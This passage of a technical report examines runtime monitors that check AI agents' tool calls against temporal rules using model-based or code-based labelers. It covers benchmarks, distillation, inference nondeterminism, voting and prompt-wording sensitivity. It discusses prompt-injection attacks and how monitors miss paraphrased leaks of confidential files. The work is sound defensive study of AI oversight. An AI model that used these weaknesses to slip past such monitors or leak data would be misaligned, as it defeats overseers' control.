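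The comparison covers two domains of MANTRA, a benchmark of tasks with manuals. In Sneaky Sasquatch, the agent treats patients according to a manual, and in τ²-retail it handles requests from a shop's customers. Two open-weight models, Qwen3 and Gemma 4, served as the agent. (Anyone can download and run an open-weight model.)

| Labeler | Sneaky Sasquatch, Qwen3 agent | Sneaky Sasquatch, Gemma 4 agent | τ²-retail, Qwen3 agent | τ²-retail, Gemma 4 agent |
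|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Five untuned open-weight models | 0.02–0.07 | 0.05–0.09 | 0.35–0.44 | 0.25–0.28 |

In Sneaky Sasquatch, whether the system works depends almost entirely on the labeler. With untuned labelers, the Qwen3 agent did much worse than with no monitor. Its Pass^3, the chance of succeeding in all three runs, was 0.02 to 0.07. Without a monitor, its Pass^5, the same measure for five runs, was 0.33 in the main results and 0.44 in a separate comparison. Its Pass^3 would be at least as high, since five successes in a row are never more likely than three. A plausible explanation is that the labeler makes mistakes in the pseudo tool call. If it extracts the wrong patient from the request, for example, the monitor will enforce duties that the user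 never gave the agent.

In τ²-retail, the labeler makes no clear difference. The scores have standard errors of about 0.06, so even the gap between 0.35 and 0.44 may be chance. The labeler was in use there, since runs in the two τ² domains later supplied 6,408 training examples, compared with 239 from Sneaky Sasquatch and another domain, Operations. Pass^3 can't distinguish between several possible explanations: every model may label retail text well enough, wrong labels may rarely affect what the monitor does, or the agents may fail for unrelated reasons.

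For the same reason, Pass^3 does not measure label accuracy. A wrong label may leave every verdict unchanged, as one of the reversed labels in section 1 did. A run with perfect labels can also fail. In one Sneaky Sasquatch task, MENTOR correctly stopped a Llama 3.1 agent from giving a patient milk before checking the inventory, and told it which call to make first. The agent never made that call, and the patient went untreated. Measuring accuracy would require a sample of labeler inputs that people have correctly labeled.

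A second comparison used Pass^5 and covered four agents in four domains. GPT-4.1 mini scored higher than GPT-4.1 in 9 of the 16 combinations, usually by a small margin. The largest gap favored GPT-4.1, which scored 0.79 against 0.58 for GPT-4.1 mini with the Gemma 4 agent in Sneaky Sasquatch. A cheaper labeler may be adequate for one manual and clearly worse for another, so an operator would have to test it on the manual they plan to use.

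### Training a small labeler

The fine-tuned Qwen3-4B in the table was trained on GPT-4.1's answers, a method called distillation. Each training example was one request to the labeler, exactly as MENTOR sends it, with GPT-4.1's answer as the target. Anand and colleagues took 6,717 examples from actual runs and added 441 reworded ones whose labels had stayed the same. Another 3,133 came from 48 invented domains. For these, the coding agent Codex wrote the specifications, texts and intended labels, and the researchers kept only the texts that GPT-4.1 labeled as intended.

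They trained the model with LoRA, which adjusts a small number of added weights instead of the whole model, and made two passes over the data. To test it on unfamiliar material, they split the benchmarks into three families, trained on two and tested on the third. The version they tested on the τ² domains had therefore seen at most 309 examples from actual runs. Much of its skill must have come from elsewhere, probably the invented domains.

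The small labeler's Pass^5 was higher than GPT-4.1's in seven of the same 16 combinations of agent and domain, lower in seven and equal in two. Anand and colleagues call the labelers comparable, which is a fair description of the average. But in Sneaky Sasquatch, where the labeler matters most, three of the four agents did worse with the small labeler, and Gemma 4's Pass^5 fell from 0.79 to 0.58.

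Distillation also trains the small model to repeat the larger one's mistakes. Nobody checked GPT-4.1's labels for the examples from actual runs. The examples from invented domains were checked, but the check removed the texts that GPT-4.1 got wrong, which were probably among the hardest. If an operator trained a labeler for `to_outsider` this way, the small model would copy GPT-4.1's judgments about who counts as an outsider. Correcting some of the training labels by hand to fit the company's own definition would be worth the effort.

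### Labels for conversations

Some systems apply temporal rules to conversations instead of tool calls, so almost every proposition is about text and few labels can come from a simple lookup. SpecGuard, Li and colleagues' monitor for attempts to get around a model's safety training, still uses deterministic procedures, called activators, instead of a learned labeler to decide the 15 propositions mentioned in section 2. Li and colleagues fixed both the propositions and the activators before the evaluation. When a proposition is true, the software stores the text that made it true, so a person can check the label against its source and replay the alarm.

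The propositions describe the user's message, the assistant's reply or the dialogue so far. Of the ten forbidden patterns, four concern a single turn and six concern two adjacent turns. Their only temporal operators are F ("eventually") and X ("at the next step"). For example, F(*p* ∧ X *q*) holds if *p* is true at some turn and *q* is true at the next. The patterns can therefore depend on older turns only through propositions about the dialogue so far, such as one stating that a harmful objective from earlier in the conversation is still active.

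Part of the temporal reasoning therefore now happens in the labeling step. The office assistant's operator could do the same by replacing `read_conf` with the proposition that the assistant has read a confidential file at some point. This would be harmless if code tracked the files. But if a model had to decide from a long transcript whether an old fact still applied, it would be doing some of the temporal reasoning that the monitor was supposed to do.

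TemporalGuard, a 2026 system by Itay Cohen, Klaus Havelund, Moran Omer and Doron Peled, also works on conversations. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, it enforces constraints in a temporal logic that refers only to the past, and the work also addresses the grounding of natural language in formulas. Rule A can also be written in this form, as G(`to_outsider` → ¬O `read_conf`), meaning that whenever a message goes to an outsider, the assistant must not have read a confidential file at that step or earlier. The same sessions satisfy both versions. In this version, the part inside G can be evaluated as soon as the current message is labeled, which is convenient for a program that has to decide whether to release the message.

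### Propositions without a model

ContrAgent, by Xiao and colleagues, uses a model only to help write the rules, and code alone assigns the labels when the agent runs. The model drafts a temporal formula with placeholders, which code fills in with tests from a fixed set. One test checks which tool the agent called, another whether an argument matches a pattern, and others check permissions or count calls. The system then translates the formula back into ordinary language for a person to review.

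The main advantages are that the labels are reproducible and that persuasive text can't change them. The labels can also be very accurate when the rules concern procedure. On 5,435 recorded unsafe sessions, Xiao and colleagues replaced the most influential label, whether the agent's main action had succeeded, with its correct value. This raised the share of unsafe sessions that their rules detected only from 75.1% to 75.4%, and they attribute the remaining misses to requirements that the rules didn't cover. A better labeler would have little to correct on such a benchmark, because the important facts can be read directly from a log entry.

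Code can sometimes avoid a semantic question by checking where a value came from. For attacks in AgentDojo, ContrAgent treats a recipient as untrusted if the address appeared in a tool's output and the user never mentioned it. It blocks the call if the recipient is also outside the set that the task requires. In recorded runs of 22 models, this reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%, with false alarms on 0.8% of harmless tasks. The benchmark supplied the set of legitimate recipients, but a company would have to compile its own.

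CaMeLoT traces the origins of values through the agent's plan before any tool runs. Any value that depends on an untrusted one becomes untrusted too, however the untrusted text is worded. If a model extracts Bob's address from a chat channel, a rule that requires a trusted recipient rejects a message to that address, even if the address is correct.

The usual objection to fixed tests is that they miss paraphrase. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their method of matching values fails once a model has rewritten the information. On R-Judge, a benchmark of agent records that people have marked as safe or unsafe, their rules found 87.0% of the unsafe records, and they describe the ones the rules missed as "semantic rather than procedural". If the assistant read the salary list and sent an outsider a summary in its own words, a search for copied text would not reliably find it.

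Fixed patterns can also match too often. Chatterji and colleagues graded the same saved responses twice, once with a model and once with patterns for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". For a version of the assistant with the safety policy in its prompt, the patterns found full or partial refusals on 98.8% of the safe prompts, while the model found them on 33.2%. The researchers treat the model's grades as estimates too, but the size of the gap suggests that the patterns often matched polite or cautious answers that helped the user.

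For tool calls, the evidence is less direct. Anand and colleagues compared MENTOR with AgentSpec, a rule system that labels text with keywords and patterns, and used the same model-driven process to write the rules for both. With the Qwen3 agent in Sneaky Sasquatch, Pass^5 was 0.69 for MENTOR and 0.41 for AgentSpec. With Qwen3.6 in Operations, AgentSpec scored higher, 0.77 to 0.70. But only MENTOR directs a blocked agent to the call it should make instead, so these differences may have little to do with labeling. Anand and colleagues say their labeler adds variability and want to know how far deterministic methods could replace it.

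Adding tests of origin would help protect the office assistant against attacks, but these tests don't determine whether an email is going to an outsider, as `to_outsider` does. If the user had typed the bookkeeper's private address, the test would let the email through, and someone would still have to decide whether she is an outsider.

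## Asking the same model the same question twice

A labeler may classify the bookkeeper as an outsider on Monday and a colleague on Tuesday, even though the operator has changed nothing. Repeat agreement is the probability that two independent runs of the same labeler on the same input give the same label. It depends on how the model chooses its answer, the server's arithmetic, and how much the model writes before answering.

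### How a model picks "yes" or "no"

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For every possible next token it computes a number called a logit, and tokens with higher logits are more likely. Suppose the labeler has to answer with a single token, and its software allows only "yes" and "no". If *d* is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", and *T* is a setting called the temperature, then

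P(yes) = 1/(1 + exp(−*d*/*T*)).

The server then samples, meaning it draws one of the two answers at random with these probabilities. For *d* = 1, the probability of "yes" is 0.73 at *T* = 1 and 0.88 at *T* = 0.5. A lower temperature makes the favored answer more likely but never changes which answer is favored. At *T* = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the draw and takes the token with the higher logit.

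If a model answers "yes" with probability *p* and "no" otherwise, two independent runs both answer "yes" with probability *p*² and both answer "no" with probability (1 − *p*)². Repeat agreement is therefore *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which has a minimum of 0.5 when *p* = 0.5.

| Logit gap *d* | P(yes) at *T* = 1 | Repeat agreement at *T* = 1 | P(yes) at *T* = 0.5 | Repeat agreement at *T* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
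| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.91 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

Halving the temperature greatly reduces disagreement between runs when one label is clearly more likely, but barely reduces it when the two labels are almost equally likely. Temperature 0 should give the same label even in those cases, because the model always picks the label with the higher logit. Some providers also accept a seed, which fixes the random draws, so even sampling at *T* = 1 should repeat. Both methods assume that the two runs produce identical logits, which they often don't.

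### Why temperature 0 is not enough

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits. With three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 becomes 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Because of this rounding, adding numbers in a different order can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical article from an AI company, gives an extreme case in ordinary Python, where (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Computing a logit involves many long sums, so a different order of addition can change it slightly.

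When a model generates text, the small graphics processor (GPU) programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, almost always add numbers in a fixed order, and they return exactly the same result when given exactly the same work. Thinking Machines Lab therefore says the usual explanation for the changing order doesn't apply to text generation. In that explanation, a GPU's many cores work at once, and whichever finishes first adds its number first.

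A server groups requests from different users into a batch and processes them together, so the amount of work varies with the size of the batch. When the batch is large, each core can compute whole sums alone. When it is small, some cores would be idle, so a fast kernel splits each sum among several cores and then combines the parts, which changes the order of addition. A kernel is batch-invariant if the result for one request doesn't depend on how many other requests are in the batch, and most kernels aren't. The office assistant's operator can send the same input twice, but can't control how many other people are using the server. Switching from GPUs to other processors doesn't remove the problem.

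How a server processes a single request can also affect the answer. Servers may process a long prompt in several pieces, or reuse stored results for an opening they have already processed, and some kernels then add numbers in a different order. This is likely to happen in labeling, because every prompt for `to_outsider` can open with the same definition and access register. The server would process that opening from scratch for the first request of the day and might reuse the results for later ones.

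These differences are small, so they can reverse a one-token label only when the two logits are nearly tied. Suppose server load can change *d* by up to 0.01. If *d* is 4 for deleting a folder, the label at temperature 0 is the same under any load. If *d* is 0.004 for the bookkeeper on a quiet server, it might be −0.003 on a busy one, and the label would change. At *T* = 1, the same shift would change the probability of "yes" by at most 0.0025, which is negligible compared with the randomness of the draw.

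The size of the real shifts depends on the number format. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two or three significant decimal digits. Between 16 and 32, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so near-ties may be more common than the example suggests.

### When the model reasons first

Many labelers write an explanation before the label. Each token of the explanation is another choice that could change between runs if two tokens are nearly tied, and once one token differs, the model continues from a different text. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing in a second run, two explanations of 500 tokens would differ with probability 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.39. The different text may then change *d* at the label by much more than a rounding error.

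Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The first 102 tokens were identical in every answer. At the next token, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". By the end there were 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. Two runs picked at random would agree at token 103 about 98% of the time, but on the whole text less than 8% of the time.

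Different texts can still lead to the same label. Queens is part of New York City, so a labeler asked whether Feynman was born in New York could answer "yes" after either wording. The experiment measures how often the wording changes, and a label at the end of the text would change at most that often.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), presented at the NeurIPS conference, measured the effect on final answers by varying the number and type of GPUs and the batch size, while always taking the most likely token. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that reasons at length, accuracy varied by up to 9% and response length by up to 9,000 tokens. The researchers attribute this to small rounding differences in early tokens that lead to different chains of reasoning. Their remedy, LayerCast, stores weights in 16 bits but does all the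 arithmetic in 32. This makes the rounding differences much smaller but doesn't fix the order of addition.

Reasoning can also make answers more consistent, presumably because it moves some cases further from a tie. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models comparing pairs of answers kept their preferences when the two answers traded places. Consistency got worse in most cases when the models had to decide without explaining first. On the harder comparisons, one Qwen3 model's inconsistency rose by 52%, while some of the strongest models held steady or improved. This measure combines randomness with sensitivity to order, so it doesn't isolate repeat agreement. The result is still a good reason to test a labeler with and without explanations before removing them to improve repeatability.

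### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For matrix multiplication, it used one configuration for every size instead of choosing the fastest for each. For attention, where the model relates a token to earlier ones, it cut long sums into pieces of fixed length instead of a varying number of equal pieces. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

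The batch-invariant software was slower. In a separate test with the smaller Qwen3-8B on one GPU, the standard software took 26 seconds to process 1,000 requests of about 100 output tokens each, and the first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds. An improved attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds, about 1.6 times the standard time. These figures are from September 2025, and the researchers had not put much effort into optimization.

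An operator can install such kernels only on a server they control, so in practice they need an open-weight model or a provider that has already installed the kernels. The guarantee also holds only if the hardware and software versions stay the same, since a different GPU may round differently.

### How often answers change

Most of the evidence on repetition comes from models used as judges, which choose the better of two answers or score a single answer. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, each compare 29 pairs of answers, 50 times per pair at temperature 1 and 10 times per pair at temperature 0. A pair's flip rate is the share of runs that differ from the most common result. At temperature 1, the average flip rate was 13.3% for GPT-4o mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. At temperature 0, it was 2.8% and 7.9%, respectively.

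Yagubyan concludes from the figures at temperature 1 that about one judgment in seven would change in a second run. That is too low for most pairs, because the flip rate measures how often a run differs from the most common answer, not from another run. With two possible answers and a flip rate *f*, two runs disagree with probability 2*f*(1 − *f*), so a flip rate of 10% means 18% disagreement. Averaged over both models, and leaving ties aside, two runs would disagree on between 14% and 24% of the pairs, depending on how evenly the flips are spread.

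Flips were spread very unevenly across pairs. The median flip rate was 4% for one model and 6% for the other, and each model gave the same result in all 50 runs on at least eight pairs. But each also had eight pairs with flip rates above 20%.

The judges probably looked less stable than a labeler would, because the pairs were deliberately close in quality and the order of the two answers was random in each run. A judge that favors whichever answer comes first would flip because its input had changed. GPT-4.1 mini had a flip rate of 50% on one pair at temperature 0, and this preference alone could explain it. Yagubyan suggests that server arithmetic explains the remaining flips at temperature 0, but the design can't separate its effect from that of answer order.

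In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) wrote 500 questions based on US appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented, and asked three 2024 models which side should win. Each model answered each question 20 times at temperature 0, after reasoning step by step. The paper calls a question unstable if even one of the 20 answers differs from the rest. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

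A legal expert then compared pairs of responses in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions. The legal analysis was sound in all of them, but the model had weighed the arguments differently in the two runs. The models were also unstable on different questions. Only 24 of the 500 were unstable for all three, so most of the instability wasn't a fixed property of the question.

Feng and colleagues, by contrast, describe their measurements as very stable. Their test suite, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each, and a judge compares every pair of answers in both orders. They ran the suite ten times on two Qwen3 models. The variance of the overall inconsistency score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.0000022 for one model and 0.0000067 for the other. In a separate test, a judge made each of 800 comparisons 20 times, and at least 97% of its judgments matched the most common judgment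 for that comparison.

### Why the figures seem to conflict

The legal study and SAGE seem to disagree mostly because they count different things. Suppose a model gives its usual answer with probability 0.97 on every question. Two runs then agree with probability 0.97² + 0.03², or about 0.94. But the probability that 20 runs all agree is about 0.54, so by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's definition about 46% of the questions would be unstable, which is between their figures for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5.

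SAGE's tiny variance is the variance of an average over 650 questions. One run of the suite contains 19,500 judgments. If 3% of them (585) differ from the usual answer, the differences partly cancel out and the overall score barely moves. Such an average is reliable enough for ranking judges, but not for the office assistant's operator, because Rule A may depend on the single label at step 2.

In *MÖVE*, a benchmark of models for the German public sector (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini scored 200 samples per task ten times, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores of a single sample varied more, with standard deviations of 0.043 to 0.054.

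The legal questions may also be harder to answer consistently, since real judges had disagreed about every one and the models reasoned at length before answering. Two other studies at temperature 0 used less extreme material. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, had 11 models judge which of two responses was safer. Eight models changed almost none of their judgments between runs, while Llama 3 70B, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o changed 3.1% to 5.7%.

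In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 16 models, some from 2026, make each judgment three to five times with any built-in reasoning suppressed. Average test–retest reliability, a measure of how well a judge agrees with itself, was 0.943 on one benchmark and 0.911 on a harder one.

| Study | Material | Runs and temperature | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
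| Yagubyan | 29 close pairs of answers | 50 at 1; 10 at 0 | runs that differ from the most common result | 13.3% and 13.9%; 2.8% and 7.9% |
| Blair-Stanek and Van Durme | 500 disputed legal questions | 20 at 0 | questions with any differing answer | 10.6% to 50.4% |
| Feng and colleagues | 800 pairs of answers | 20 | judgments that match the most common one | at least 97% |
| Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant | 2,303 pairs of responses | repeated at 0 | judgments that change between runs | near 0% for most models, up to 5.7% |
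| Norman and colleagues | two benchmarks of paired answers | 3 to 5 at 0 | test–retest reliability | 0.943 and 0.911 on average |

A labeler can be highly repeatable without being valid, because a consistent bias can also produce repeatable answers. The labeler in section 2 that always answers "false" is one example. In the study by Norman and colleagues, the small model Qwen3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, but it also had the strongest tendency of all the judges to favor an answer because of its position.

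### From judges to labelers

None of these studies tested propositions about tool calls. Judges choose between two texts that may be equally good, whereas most questions about `to_outsider` should be easy once the register is in the prompt. A labeler would then have large logit gaps on most calls and small ones on a few, and its average repeat agreement would be higher than the judges'. That average could still hide unreliable labels on one recurring kind of call. If 98% of calls always get the same label and the other 2% get either label with equal probability, average repeat agreement is 0.99, but that 2% might consist entirely of weekly emails to the bookkeeper.

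An operator can measure how often a model disagrees with itself by labeling a sample of stored inputs twice. If all 300 inputs in a sample get the same label both times, the true rate of disagreement is probably below 1%, since a rate of 1% would produce at least one disagreement about 95% of the time. To find the calls for which either label is almost equally likely, the operator has to repeat the doubtful ones many more times, because three runs are too few to distinguish a 0.6 probability of a given label from a 0.9 probability.

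Each repeated run must also call the model again. Norman and colleagues switched off response caching because a cache would return the first response again, producing perfect agreement without using the model. At temperature 0, the operator should spread the runs over busy and quiet hours, because two requests sent a second apart may agree only because they face almost the same load.

### Majority voting

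A labeler can ask the model several times and return the most common answer. With three votes, an answer that has probability *p* in each run wins with probability

*m* = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

Suppose a model chooses between two labels and gives the more likely one with probability *p* on each independent run. A majority vote of three runs then gives that label with probability *m* = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). The first term is the chance that all three runs give it, and the second is the chance that exactly two do. Two such votes agree with each other with probability *m*² + (1 − *m*)². If *p* is 0.9, *m* is 0.972, and voting raises repeat agreement from 0.82 to 0.95. If *p* is 0.6, *m* is 0.648, and repeat agreement rises from 0.52 to 0.54.

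| Probability of the favored answer | 1 vote | 3 votes | 5 votes | 11 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |
| 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.99 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

Voting therefore helps least on the tool calls where it is most needed, and each extra vote requires another call to the model. With three votes, the labeler can skip the third when the first two agree.

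Yagubyan's data show the same pattern. A single run matched the majority answer across all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. The formula predicts that a majority vote over three runs would raise this to 95% if every pair were equally unstable. Three votes actually reached about 90%, and it took 11 to reach 95%. The unstable half of the pairs needed 15 votes to reach 90%. An operator who knows only a labeler's average stability will overestimate how much voting helps.

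The formula also assumes that the votes are independent. At temperature 0 they may not be, because only the arithmetic varies between runs. Three requests sent together could all return "yes" when the server is quiet and all return "no" when it is busy. Sampling at a higher temperature makes the votes more independent, but for a one-token label it adds the variation that voting is meant to remove. With *d* = 1, the majority of three votes at *T* = 1 has a repeat agreement of 0.71, while a single run at temperature 0 would almost always give the same label. Voting makes more sense when the labeler reasons first, or when the operator can't set the temperature. For example, OpenAI's o1 had a fixed temperature of 1 when Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested it, and it was unstable on 14 of 50 legal questions.

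Taking more votes also makes a wrong label more likely when the model usually gives the wrong answer. If the model answers "no" with probability 0.9 and the right label is "yes", taking the majority of three votes raises the chance of a wrong label from 0.9 to 0.972.

### Using a probability instead of votes

Some labelers compare the model's probability for "yes" with a threshold, as did the system by Chatterji and colleagues described in section 3. For a one-token label, a threshold of 0.5 gives in one call the same label as the majority of a very large number of votes at *T* = 1. It also gives the same label as temperature 0, so it is no more stable. However, the software could use the probability to return "unknown" in close cases, such as between 0.4 and 0.6, provided the monitor accepts that value. A small change in the logits could then turn "yes" into "unknown", but not into "no".

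An operator who worries about leaks might choose a lower threshold for `to_outsider`, but this would only move the unstable region. At a threshold of 0.2, rounding errors would decide the labels for the five emails in section 3, which each have a probability of 0.2. The equivalent rule for votes, which labels a message "yes" if any of three votes is "yes", would label each of these emails "yes" with probability 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49, so its labels would be unstable too.

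Token probabilities are less useful after the model has reasoned. If the model has just concluded that the bookkeeper is an outsider, the probability of "yes" will be close to 1. In another run, it may reach a different conclusion and the probability may be close to 0. A reader can't tell from either number alone that the two explanations were about equally likely. Measuring that uncertainty would require repeating the whole run and either counting votes or averaging the probabilities.

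Many operators won't have token probabilities. Norman and colleagues left out an analysis that needed them because most providers in their study didn't supply them. Operators can instead ask the model to state a probability, but that number is generated text and can change between runs like any other answer. When Yagubyan's judges scored the same answer repeatedly at temperature 1, on a scale from 1 to 10, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. In Dalerci and colleagues' tests at temperature 0, the standard deviation was around 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. If stated probabilities vary by a similar amount, a threshold of 0.5 would give unreliable labels for tool calls that the model usually puts between about 0.45 and 0.55. Averaging several stated probabilities would narrow that range, but it would take as many model calls as voting.

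## Changing the wording of the question or the version of the model

Suppose the office assistant's operator replaces the word "outsider" in the labeler's prompt with "external recipient", and the provider later replaces the model with a newer version. Each change creates a new labeler, because the prompt and the model are both part of it. The old and new labelers could each give the same label every time they are rerun on the same call, but still label calls involving the bookkeeper differently from each other.

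### The question and the text being labeled

A labeler's input contains a question and the text to be labeled, and either can be reworded. The operator controls the question, which includes the definition of the proposition, the instructions and the permitted answers. The text comes from the session and may be an email, a recipient's name or a tool's result.

The operator seldom edits the question, but each edit can affect every later label. The text being labeled differs from call to call, and the operator can't control how people and tools phrase it. A labeler might be reliable when the question is reworded but not when an email is, so each kind of rewording needs its own test.

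### How much the wording of the question matters

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 models from eight developers on pairs of questions that differ only in wording. One of its four tasks is close to labeling. A model reads one of 250 statements and answers YES or NO to whether it is true. One pair of questions is "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Each model judged each statement twice with each wording, which separates the effect of wording from ordinary variation between runs.

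Suppose a labeler answers "yes" with probability *p* to one wording and *q* to the other. Two runs, one with each wording, agree with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). The loss of agreement from rewording is the average repeat agreement of the two wordings minus this probability. By the formula for repeat agreement in section 4, this equals (*p* − *q*)². For *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.4, the loss is 0.25. It is 1 if the labeler always answers "yes" to one wording and "no" to the other.

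Rewording the true-or-false statements lowered agreement by an average of 0.057, compared with repeated runs of the same wording, for the 24 models whose repeated runs agreed at least 90% of the time. For a model whose answers barely vary between runs, a drop of that size means that rewording reverses about one label in 18. The drop ranged from 0.012 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.140 for Magistral Small. A small drop is a good sign only if repeat agreement is high, since a labeler that tossed a coin for both wordings would show no drop.

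Another task was to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a summary holds together, and the average loss was 0.181. Merging the ratings into "high" and "low" reduced this to 0.074. An operator who only needs a true-or-false label should therefore avoid storing a five-point score.

The study has two main gaps. It includes no OpenAI models, and no independent person or model checked that the paired questions ask for the same judgment.

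In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect. They gave five models five wordings of each question at a temperature close to zero. On the four yes-or-no questions about dialogue, such as whether a response is understandable, average agreement between wordings ranged from 0.26 to 0.39, measured by a version of κ for more than two labelings. This κ was 0.89 when the models received the same prompt five times, and 0.80 for ten people who followed the reworded instructions.

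Part of the difference from JudgeSense may come from κ, which can be low despite high agreement when one label is rare. Suppose a model labels 5% of calls as messages to outsiders under each of two wordings, and the labels match on 94% of calls. The agreement expected by chance is 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905, so κ is only (0.94 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. This low value reflects a real problem, because out of every 100 calls, eight get the label "outsider" under at least one wording and only two get it under both.

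The paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. On yes-or-no tasks, the original wording matched the majority of the five wordings in 94.7% of cases, yet the reported rate of identical judgments is only 32%. If each wording had differed from the majority in 5.3% of cases, all five would have agreed in at least 73%. Either the other four wordings differed from the majority far more often, or the two figures measure different things. For a short yes-or-no question, JudgeSense gives the better first estimate.

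The definition of `to_outsider` is longer than that and has exceptions, so it may be more sensitive to rewording. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested models that judge safety against a written policy. Moving the policy's exceptions from their clauses into a section at the front, without changing the content, reversed up to 9.1% of judgments beyond the normal variation between runs. For GPT-5.4 mini, each rewrite changed 7% to 9% of judgments, but 6.8% changed even without a rewrite. After adjusting for this, the effect of rewriting was 1.1% and not statistically significant.

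In a smaller test, Yagubyan gave two judges ten questions with two prompts, 20 times each. The most common preference differed between the prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. One prompt also asked the judge to work step by step, so wording alone may not explain the differences.

An operator can't reliably predict which prompt edits will leave the model's judgments unchanged. Subasic and colleagues scored how similar their prompts were in meaning and found almost no correlation between those scores and how well the resulting judgments agreed (*r* = −0.11). No wording was consistently the best across datasets.

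### Testing the office assistant's prompt

The operator can test each kind of edit on the same stored calls, running the old and new prompts twice each.

| Change | Test | Labels should |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | In `to_outsider`, replace "outsider" with "external recipient" and keep the definition | stay the same |
| Order of the definition | Move the sentence about contractors to the start | stay the same |
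| Reversed polarity | Ask whether a call is irreversible, then whether it is not | all reverse |
| Answer order | Offer "no or yes" instead of "yes or no" | stay the same |
| Examples | Reorder the examples of `irreversible`, then remove one | stay the same |
| Irrelevant context | Add the canteen menu to the input for `to_outsider` | stay the same |
| Relevant context | Extend the time limit in `irreversible` from 7 to 30 days | change only from true to false |
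| Several propositions | Ask about `to_outsider` alone, then together with `irreversible`, in both orders | stay the same |

The test with the longer time limit checks whether the labeler uses the definition. An action that the user can fully reverse within 7 days is also reversible within 30, so no label should change from false to true. If no labels change, even for a folder that stays in the bin for 20 days before someone restores it, the labeler may be ignoring the time limit.

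**Answer order.** Most evidence about order comes from model judges that compare two long answers. Feng and colleagues swapped the answers in 1,120 pairs and found that judgments were inconsistent for 25.3% of pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% with a small Qwen3 model and 76.2% with Llama 3 8B. Swapping the order of "yes" and "no" in a labeler's prompt probably has a much smaller effect, but this is easy to test.

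**Examples.** Adding examples can change how often a model answers "yes" without making it more accurate. Subasic and colleagues asked a Llama model to predict which judgments needed a second check with other wordings. Going by their published rates, the model without examples correctly classified 94% of the judgments that needed a check and 4% of those that didn't. With five examples in the prompt, it correctly classified 58% and 32%, and the average of the two rates fell slightly, from 49% to 45%. If most of the examples for `irreversible` are deletions labeled "true", the operator should check for the same kind of shift.

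Adding context to the prompt can also make judgments more consistent. When Feng and colleagues had judges write their own criteria before comparing answers, inconsistency between the two orders of the answers fell by 16.1%. The office assistant already has criteria in its operational definitions and should keep using them, because criteria that the model writes anew for each call could differ between calls.

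Asking about several propositions in one prompt reduces the number of calls, but the answer to one question may influence the next. The closest evidence concerns prompts with several items rather than several questions. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through direct requests and through agent software that sent items in batches of 50. Repeat agreement on the true-or-false statements was 1.000 with direct requests and 0.910 with the agent software. Batching may not be the cause, because the software also gave the researchers no control over the temperature.

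One batch was missing eight answers. The researchers discarded it and reran it, since a missing answer would have moved every later label to the wrong item. A labeler that answers several questions at once should return the proposition's name and the step number with each label.

Under the office definitions, making content readable by an outsider counts as irreversible, so any call with `to_outsider` true must also have `irreversible` true. This provides one more check on a combined prompt, which code can run on every call without a human label.

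### Asking the opposite question

Exactly one of a proposition and its negation is true, so if the labeler answers "yes" to both or "no" to both for the same call, one answer is wrong. If this happens on a share *c* of calls, the error rate averaged over the two questions is at least *c*/2, as with disagreement between runs.

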